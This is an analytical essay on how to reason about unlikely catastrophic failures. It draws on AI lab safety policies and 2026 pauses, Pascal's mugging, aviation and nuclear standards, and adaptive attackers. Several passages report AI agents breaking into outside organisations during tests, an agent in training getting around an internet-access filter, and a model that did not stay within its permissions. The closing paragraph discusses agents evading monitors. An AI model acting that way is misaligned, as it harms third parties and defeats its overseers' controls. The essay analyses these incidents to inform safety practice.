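Version 3.0, in force since 24 February 2026, is a complete rewrite built on documents called Frontier Safety Roadmaps and Risk Reports. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, February 2026) reports that the company dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor. One argument for the change is that a company that stops alone may let a less careful rival take the lead. But the value of a test interval or a safety margin depends on what the developer does when a test result is worrying. An outsider could work out in advance when the first policy committed Anthropic to stop, but that now also depends on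 how far ahead Anthropic believes it is.

### What it means that OpenAI "cannot rule out" a danger

OpenAI sorts dangerous abilities into levels, the top two being High and Critical. It has sometimes assigned a model to a level without proof that it belonged there. In February 2026 it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity as a precaution, according to the model's system card. On 7 August it announced that it "cannot rule out" that Astra, then unreleased, would reach Critical, and it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. It confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and began a limited release two days later, in which only a small group of testers could use the model's full cyber abilities.

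Under this approach, a developer adds protections unless tests show that a model lacks a dangerous ability, instead of waiting, as is usual, for a test to show that it has one. This makes sense when tests often miss things. Qualys's long run of failures against OpenSSH shows how little an unsuccessful attempt can prove.

The rule still depends on judging probabilities. As an invented example, suppose a model has a 30 percent chance of having a dangerous ability, and tests would detect that ability 80 percent of the time if it were there. If the tests find nothing, the chance is still about 8 percent. More cautious companies would be less willing to rule the ability out at that point. Yudkowsky wanted designs that would be safe whether or not the model had the ability.

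OpenAI took its precaution before Astra's public release, and so before the public could do any harm with the model. But OpenAI's systems had already caused harm in July, in the attack on Hugging Face during an internal test. A rule that applies mainly at release doesn't prevent harm from a model already running inside the company.

### The pauses of 2026

Most of that year's pauses followed an incident. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had put a two-week pause on reinforcement learning (training by reward) intended for models it was about to deploy. Its *Path to Astra* (September 2026) adds that the company kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. Both decisions came after the attack on Hugging Face and may well have prevented further harm. Delaying the largest run was also precautionary, since that run hadn't started.

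Anthropic's case was similar. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) reported that the company had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. A month earlier, Anthropic had disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, some dating back to April. Here T was a matter of months.

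OpenAI paused again in September. The Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026) that on 20 September an agent in training had got around a filter on its internet access and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run, then said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed US government websites. Depending on which account is right, OpenAI either stopped a great deal of work over a breach that seems to have done little damage or acted months after the warning signs, respectively.

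OpenAI promised not to resume until it was confident it had additional safeguards. It stopped its models after someone noticed that they had misbehaved, whereas Yudkowsky's self-suspending system would have stopped even if it had done nothing wrong.

OpenAI acted at an earlier stage with GPT-6.1 Astra, before the public could use the model. According to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026), the company cancelled a release planned for October because tests showed that the model did not reliably stay within its permissions. This is the clearest of these cases of a developer acting before harm, though the cancellation protected only against harm after release.

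### Expecting slow progress without relying on it

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, expects AI to transform the economy over decades. He thinks AI systems will have to learn much of what they need from real work in real organisations, which limits how fast they can improve. He and Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, debate that view in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation from April 2025. Cotra treats a new model's ability to escape and copy itself as something to watch for. Narayanan answers that people should assume every model has that ability. "Safety shouldn't rely on that being difficult," he says.

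He calls this partly a conservative assumption. It is close to Yudkowsky's reasoning about the speed of improvement, even though he disagrees with Yudkowsky about how fast AI will improve. A person can therefore think a sudden jump is unlikely and still refuse to make safety depend on that belief.

But Narayanan would respond differently, because he worries that many proposed protections make the world more fragile. They try to prevent a dangerous situation entirely and leave nobody prepared if they fail. If weak models spread first, people can build defences and strengthen them as the models improve, but they will have had no practice if the first model to escape is extremely powerful. Unlike Yudkowsky, who wants a system that never does harm at any speed, Narayanan expects some harm and wants it to come early and in small amounts.

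Cotra points out that this assumes defenders can keep up with attackers and that there will be a clear warning before it is too late. Defenders might not keep up if powerful AI systems worked together against human control. Narayanan accepts that he is making both assumptions. He adds that if no warning comes, it will most likely be because people weren't measuring the right things.

When Cotra asks why he expects enough warning, he gives three reasons. First, he thinks progress will be continuous by default. Second, he thinks researchers can help make it so by how they organise their work. Third, without continuity, the case for burdensome precautions starts to resemble the case for preparing for aliens who might land tomorrow. The third reason is a good one for wanting evidence before asking governments to act, but it doesn't make continuous progress more likely, since a sudden jump might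 happen even if nobody could justify a policy against it.

Cotra is most worried that AI companies will use their best systems mainly for their own research and put little effort into products. Progress could then be steady inside a company but look sudden to everyone else when the company applies its systems to the wider world. For a regulator, T includes the time needed to learn what the company already knows. Cotra suggests requiring companies to reveal how they use AI internally, including whether they have begun to let it make important decisions. Narayanan strongly supports the idea and says that evidence of companies rapidly handing over broad responsibilities to AI would substantially change his views. He adds that revealing this evidence would itself make progress more continuous for everyone else.

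## When a very unlikely failure is worth the cost of preventing

Nobody can prove that Narayanan's aliens won't land tomorrow, but almost everyone would consider preparing for them a waste of money. The usual way to settle such cases is to compare what a precaution costs with the average loss it prevents. A precaution pays if

C < (p₀ − p₁) × L

where C is its cost, p₀ is the chance of the failure without it, p₁ is the chance with it, and L is the loss if the failure happens. Suppose a $50,000 change cuts the chance of a $100 million loss from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000. The average saving is $90,000, so the change is worth making.

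This rule explains why people who disagree about unlikely failures in general often agree about particular ones. Hashing passwords, for example, is so easy that even a small reduction in risk justifies it. People argue about expensive precautions, where they seldom know the probabilities and often underestimate C.

### Costs that are easy to leave out

People who propose a precaution usually count the work of building it but are more likely to forget the burden of running it. This omission was part of Schneier's complaint about worst-case thinking in 2010.

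A safety mechanism that stops a system will sometimes stop it unnecessarily. Suppose a monitor suspends an AI training run whenever it detects an unusually large improvement. If it has a 1 percent chance of a false alarm each day, and each false alarm costs $1 million in delay, false alarms cost about $3.65 million a year on average. Suppose also that a dangerous breakthrough has a one-in-1,000 chance of happening each year and would do $1 billion of damage, and that the monitor would catch it 90 percent of the time. The monitor then prevents an average of $900,000 of damage a year, so it isn't worth running. It would be worth running if the damage were $10 billion. Frequent false alarms also teach operators to restart the system without checking it, which lowers the 90 percent figure.

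A precaution can also cause failures. If a new mechanism removes a one-in-a-million risk of failure but has a one-in-100,000 chance of causing an equally bad one, it replaces the original risk with one ten times as large. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States, gives an example in *System Design and Analysis* (2024). It lists devices that protect equipment from overheating among the things that might disable several supposedly separate systems at once, because they might disconnect more than one system.

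Finally, a precaution can pass the test and still be a mistake if the same money could prevent more losses elsewhere. Suppose a team has $1 million and two ways to spend it, one that prevents $2 million of losses on average and one that prevents $20 million. Both are worth more than they cost, but the team can afford only one. Christiano argues along these lines for working on the likelier AI failures first. When money or time is short, the team should rank precautions by how much loss each prevents per dollar, rather than accept every one that passes.

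### How far to trust a very small estimate

For very unlikely failures, p₀ usually comes from somebody's calculation. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such a calculation gives the chance of a disaster only if the reasoning behind it is sound. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

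where the vertical bar means "given".

In one example, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The argument looks very solid, so a reader might give it only a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed. The catastrophe still seems unlikely if the argument is flawed, so the reader puts its chance in that case at one in a thousand too. The chance that the argument is sound and the catastrophe happens is then about 10^−9, and the chance that the argument is flawed and the catastrophe happens is 10^−6. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

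If the catastrophe would cost $10 billion, the report's figure justifies spending up to $10 to eliminate the risk, and the corrected figure justifies about $10,000. But nearly all of that larger sum is worth spending only on a precaution that would still work if the report were wrong. An extra safeguard against the one mechanism analysed in the report might do nothing about a mechanism missing from it. A design that doesn't rely on the report's reasoning reduces the larger of the two terms, which gives designers a reason to follow Coral and remove assumptions.

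Ord and colleagues argue that a possible flaw in an estimate of one in a billion is a reason to raise it, because the true risk could be much higher but hardly any lower. They add that even if their own paper had a 90 percent chance of being wrong, a reader should still raise the report's figure to about one in ten million.

One in a thousand looks like an optimistic estimate of how often careful work contains a serious error. Journals retracted about six in every 100,000 papers in a large biomedical database, but in a statistical model, the rate would be between one in 1,000 and one in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital staff seem to get drug doses wrong 1 to 2 percent of the time, even though they know that lives depend on their arithmetic. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but their model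 left out a reaction involving lithium-7. The bomb yielded 15 megatons, and its fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

Their main example is the fear that a particle collider might destroy the Earth. Before physicists started the RHIC collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory, one analysis put the chance that it would produce a dangerous form of matter at less than two in a billion per year. The analysis had about 30 steps. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 percent, more than a million times the estimated risk.

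The RHIC collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in the safety argument that experts had missed. The argument relied on the fact that natural collisions had not destroyed the Earth, but people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this and still concluded that the risk was below one in a trillion per year.

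This case also shows how much depends on P(X | not A), the chance of disaster if the argument fails. If that chance is one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the total in the worked example falls to about two in a billion and the justified spending to about $20. Ord and colleagues admit that nobody has much idea what this number should be. For the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) in Geneva, they supposed that society would accept 1,000 expected deaths and that only one safety argument in 10,000 of this quality was flawed. The chance of disaster given a flaw would then have to be below 0.15 percent, and they thought it overly bold to assume this without a further argument. Many physicists would probably say that 0.15 percent is absurdly high for a disaster that no accepted theory predicts. The formula doesn't settle that disagreement, but it shows that this is the number they should be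 arguing about. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote the LHC's safety analysis, spoke of a probability below 10^−40. The difference between 10^−40 and 10^−30 wouldn't matter if the analysis has even a tiny chance of being wrong.

Further arguments can reduce the doubt. Suppose a second team reaches the same one-in-a-billion figure by an independent route, which also has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed. Both arguments then fail only one time in a million, and the total risk falls to about two in a billion. The LHC's safety analysis used three arguments. The first was that tiny black holes would evaporate. The second was that any that didn't evaporate would be unable to lose their electric charge, so similar ones produced by cosmic rays would already have stopped in the Earth or other bodies without destroying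 them. The third was that, even if the first two were wrong, the survival of very dense stars showed that any black holes must grow too slowly to matter. Like Amber's seven keys, which shared a disk, real arguments are seldom fully independent, since physicists who learned from the same textbooks can share a mistake.

Forecasts about AI have much weaker support than collider physics, so the correction matters at less extreme odds. Suppose a forecaster in the overnight conversation had put the chance of a dangerous leap at one in 10,000. If his model of AI progress had a 10 percent chance of being badly wrong, and a leap had a 5 percent chance in that case, the total would be about 0.5 percent, or 50 times his estimate. These numbers are invented, but anyone who wants to rely on the one-in-10,000 figure has to explain why their own estimates of these two chances are much smaller.

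### Pascal's mugging

If no argument is ever certain, no danger has a probability of zero, but that alone doesn't justify a precaution against every danger. Ord and colleagues give the example of dropping a pencil. Nobody can completely rule out that this will destroy the world, but nobody knows of a way it could, so *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world, and the two risks cancel out. This reasoning doesn't cover dangers for which somebody can describe a mechanism, however far-fetched.

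*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) illustrates the best-known objection to acting on tiny probabilities. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal to hand over his wallet, and promises to repay him by magic with extra days of happy life. Pascal thinks there is one chance in 10 quadrillion (10^16) that the mugger will keep the promise. The contents of the wallet are worth one happy day to him. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days (10^18), which makes the expected gain 100 days in exchange for one, so Pascal gives him the wallet. Yudkowsky, a leading advocate of conservative design, had named the problem in 2007.

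Pascal can decide sensibly about ordinary offers, but the mugger searches for one that defeats his decision rule. The mugger starts with smaller promises and keeps raising the amount until Pascal's calculation favours handing over the money. An attacker searches for an input that breaks a program in much the same way. A regulator who funded protection against whichever disaster sounded largest would have the same weakness as Pascal.

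Pascal could reply that he should trust the mugger less as the promise grows, as he does early in the dialogue when he says he is much less likely to see 20,000 livres than 100. Baumann (2009) notes in *Counting on numbers* that the mugger never objects to this. The reply works if the probability falls at least as fast as the promise rises. The economist Robin Hanson suggested a related remedy, a "leverage penalty" that lowers the probability of any story in which one person can affect an enormous number of others. According to Wikipedia's *Pascal's mugging*, Yudkowsky objects that the penalty might also lead people to dismiss such a story when they have enough evidence to take it seriously.

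Pascal could also deny that a larger reward is always proportionally better. The dialogue depends on his setting no upper limit on how good an outcome can be. Most engineering decisions have such a limit. If the worst a program can do is lose its owner $10 billion, a one-in-10-quadrillion chance of failure justifies spending about a ten-thousandth of a cent, and a mugger can't raise that figure by threatening something worse. The problem is harder for people who count every life that might exist in the future. *Pascal’s Mugger Strikes Again* replaces the mugger's magic with plausible facts about the long-term future and realistic odds that an everyday action affects whether humanity has one.

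Another remedy is to treat any probability below some threshold as zero. Schneier's *Terrorist Attacks and Comparable Risks, Part 1* quotes a study that uses a conventional threshold of this kind, under which a risk is nearly unacceptable when it kills one person in 100,000 each year. The annual risk of dying from terrorism in the United States and Canada was about one in 3.5 million, so deaths would have had to rise 35-fold to reach that level. The study concluded that terrorism outside war zones didn't justify much more spending.

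A threshold stops the mugger, but it has two weaknesses. First, people can get almost any danger below it by dividing the danger into small enough pieces, as with Shlegeris's 100 unlikely scenarios. Second, a threshold for individual risk doesn't account for how many people die together. In a country of 300 million, an annual risk of one in 100,000 per person could mean 3,000 separate deaths every year or a one in 100,000 chance each year that everyone dies at once. Many people would pay more to prevent everyone dying at once.

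Some people who worry about AI say the objection doesn't apply to them, because the probabilities they have in mind aren't tiny. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) makes this reply, and the EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* similarly compares work on such risks with voting, which people do for a small chance of making a difference without considering it a mugging. The reply seems right about AI disaster as a whole, since even Christiano gave a fast takeoff a one-in-three chance, but it doesn't extend to every edge case. A team that wants to spend a year guarding against one exotic bug has to justify the year by the share of AI risk that the work would remove, not by the total.

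### The aviation standard

Civil aviation regulators limit how likely a catastrophic failure can be. A failure is catastrophic if it would kill more than one person, usually with the loss of the aircraft. The FAA requires every such failure to be "extremely improbable", which means that it is not expected to happen during the working life of all aircraft of that type. The probability must be about one in a billion or less per flight hour. A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so no manufacturer can confirm the figure by flying a test aircraft until the failure occurs.

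The one-in-a-billion figure comes from the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. British regulators estimated that severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours, and that roughly a tenth of them resulted from the design of aircraft systems. They therefore wanted the chance of an accident from Concorde's systems to be below one in ten million per hour. Adding up every possible hazard proved impractical, so they assumed there were at most 100 possible catastrophic failures and gave each an equal share of that limit, which was one in a billion per hour. The FAA has kept the number because aircraft designed this way have had an acceptable safety record.

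That number doesn't come from comparing costs and benefits, and the cost rule would give different results for different aircraft. If a crash costs $3 billion, removing a failure with a one-in-a-billion chance per hour is worth $3 for every hour flown. That could justify spending $270 million on the fix for an aircraft whose fleet flies 90 million hours, but only $3 million for one whose fleet flies a million hours.

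The FAA doesn't let manufacturers rely on the number alone. They must also assume that any single part will fail during a flight, "regardless of its probability", and show that this would not be catastrophic. The rule treats several failures as one if the manufacturer can't show that they are independent, which would rule out a design like Amber's seven keys. However, manufacturers may disregard a failure that any knowledgeable, experienced person would agree could not happen, as long as they don't use a probability calculation to argue for this. They also don't have to assume that a single failure will coincide with extremely rare weather or operating conditions. Separate rules cover a few other cases, such as an engine rotor that bursts out of its casing.

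These two requirements correspond roughly to the two terms in the formula from *Probing the Improbable*. The one-in-a-billion limit controls the risk if the analysis is right. The ban on catastrophic single failures offers some protection if the analysis is wrong, because an engineer who has badly overestimated one part's reliability still has another part to rely on. Much of this resembles what Yudkowsky asks for, since manufacturers have to design for nearly any single failure, however unlikely. But the requirements are more limited, because manufacturers may use probabilities to dismiss combinations of failures.

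That permission caused trouble when one of the failures was hidden. If a backup has broken without anyone noticing, the next fault may be fatal. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) acknowledges that accidents had happened partly because the old standards didn't control this risk well enough. Manufacturers must now limit the likelihood of a catastrophe from two failures if either could stay hidden for more than one flight. American accident investigators had also asked the FAA to have manufacturers justify the assumptions behind their safety assessments of new technology and include some conservatism. The agency's guidance now says that if nobody can validate a crucial assumption, the manufacturer should build in an extra margin or show that the conclusion doesn't depend on it.

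### Attacks on nuclear plants

The aviation standard covers faults and errors, and nobody could calculate a comparable rate for terrorist attacks. For nuclear plants, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) instead defines a "design-basis threat", the attack that a plant's own security must be able to defeat. The definition it adopted in 2007 leaves out attacks by aircraft. NRC's *Consideration of Aircraft Impacts for New Nuclear Power Reactors* (2009) says this is because private guards with legal weapons cannot reasonably be expected to stop an airliner, and because defending against enemies of the United States is the government's job. Neither reason depends on how likely an attack is. The definition sets out what a plant's owner is responsible for, and an attack it leaves out can still destroy the plant.

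The NRC covered part of this gap in other ways. In February 2002, five months after the 11 September attacks, it ordered every operating plant to prepare for large fires and explosions from any cause, including an aircraft. Plants could follow this order without estimating the odds of any particular attack. Clive Robinson suggested a similar approach when he grouped lightning with other causes of fire. The agency considered these preparations necessary for adequate protection of the public and made them permanent in 2009.

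The same year, the NRC went further for new reactors. Their designers had to analyse the impact of a large commercial aircraft and show that the reactor core would stay cool or the containment building around it would stay intact, and that the used fuel would stay cool or its storage pool would hold. The design had to achieve this with less reliance on operators, who might be dead or overwhelmed. An earlier draft had asked for protection only "to the extent practicable", but the final rule dropped that phrase. The NRC described the rule as an enhancement beyond adequate protection and didn't apply it to existing reactors. This makes sense under the cost rule, since moving a pump or thickening a wall on paper costs far less than rebuilding a working plant.

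In April 2026 the NRC partly reversed itself. *The Sunset Rule* (2026) keeps the aircraft requirement in force only until 8 April 2027 unless the agency extends it. A presidential order had required the agency to set expiry dates for certain regulations. The NRC also argued that other rules now cover much of the same danger, that better airport security and hardened cockpits have made an aircraft attack much less likely, and that the safety gain may no longer justify the cost. It had estimated the costs in 2009 but never quantified the benefits.

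Members of the public, two state agencies and an academic organisation objected. Some pointed out that the rule on fires and explosions deals mainly with what operators do after an impact, whereas the aircraft rule affects how the plant is designed. The NRC agreed that the two rules have slightly different aims, but replied that the aircraft rule had never been necessary for adequate protection. *NRC Moves to (Again) Sunset Aircraft Impact Assessment Rule* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morgan Lewis, notes that the agency will take further comments before deciding whether to remove the requirement.

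The argument from lower odds is legitimate under the cost rule, because a precaution worth its cost in 2009 may not be worth it after p₀ has fallen. But the new p₀ depends on airlines and airports, which reactor designers don't control. A hardened cockpit door also stops only an attacker who is outside the cockpit. In 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot used one to lock his captain out and crashed the plane, killing all 150 people aboard.

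### Attackers who respond to the estimate

An attacker can also read or guess the defenders' analysis and plan around it. American agencies have often ranked terrorist threats by risk, calculated as the chance of an attack (threat) times the chance that it succeeds (vulnerability) times the damage it does (consequence). The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox argues in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”* (2008) that this formula can mislead the people who use it to set priorities.

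One of his objections is that the formula ignores correlations between its parts. Suppose a target is well guarded half the time and badly guarded the other half. When it is badly guarded, the chance of an attack and the chance that an attack succeeds are both 90 percent. When it is well guarded, both are 10 percent. Each averages 50 percent, so the formula gives a 25 percent chance of a successful attack. The true chance is 41 percent, because the attacker prefers to attack when the target is badly guarded.

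A deeper objection is that an intelligent attacker has no fixed probability of choosing a particular target, because he learns, plans and responds to what the defender does. Cox would have the defender predict the attacker's best response to each possible defence, then choose the defence for which that response does the least damage.

*How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) gives examples of how an estimate can change what it estimates. Suppose experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely, and an attacker reads the list. He avoids the top two because the defenders will be ready for them, and the bottom two because they probably won't work. He chooses the third, so the attacks the experts considered most likely never happen. A less confident attacker might use the list to find the attack most likely to succeed, and choose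 the one at the top. The experts would then be right even if they had ranked the attacks at random.

Secrecy doesn't solve the problem, because the attacker can do his own research. In another of their examples, he can attack city A, with a 30 percent chance of success, or city B, with a 60 percent chance. A successful attack on an undefended city kills a million people. The defender can protect one city heavily, which cuts the deaths there to 100,000, or protect both lightly, which cuts the deaths in either to 200,000. B looks like the obvious target, so a defender who relies on conventional analysis puts all the protection there.

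Now suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether the attack on B would work. He has a 40 percent chance of learning that it wouldn't, and then he attacks A. Protecting only B saves 540,000 lives on average, and splitting the protection saves 576,000. The expected deaths under different assumptions about the attacker's research, which follow from the same figures, are these:

| What the attacker can find out in advance | Protect B heavily | Protect both lightly |
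|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B would work | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether each attack would work | 342,000 | 144,000 |

Protecting only B is better if the attacker can learn nothing, but much worse if he can investigate both cities. Brown and Cox recommend that a defender who doesn't know which case applies choose the option whose worst result is least bad, which here means splitting the protection. This is a form of worst-case thinking, but the defender considers only cases that fit what she knows, which excludes threats like a mugger from the Seventh Dimension.

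They also say that the defender's risk is lowest when the attacker can investigate both attacks, because he will then sometimes find that neither would work and give up. The chance of an attack is indeed lowest in this case, at 72 percent, but every attack he makes will succeed. Without any defence, he would therefore kill 720,000 people on average, compared with 600,000 if he could find out nothing.

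The same problem arises when developers estimate how often an AI agent will get past a monitor. If they measure this on tasks where the agent has no reason to evade the monitor, they may find a rate of one in 10,000, but they can infer very little from that about an agent that is trying to evade it. Cox's method would have them work out the agent's best response to each monitor they might build. To do that, they need to know what the agent is trying to achieve, which OpenAI got wrong in its first account of the attack on Hugging Face.
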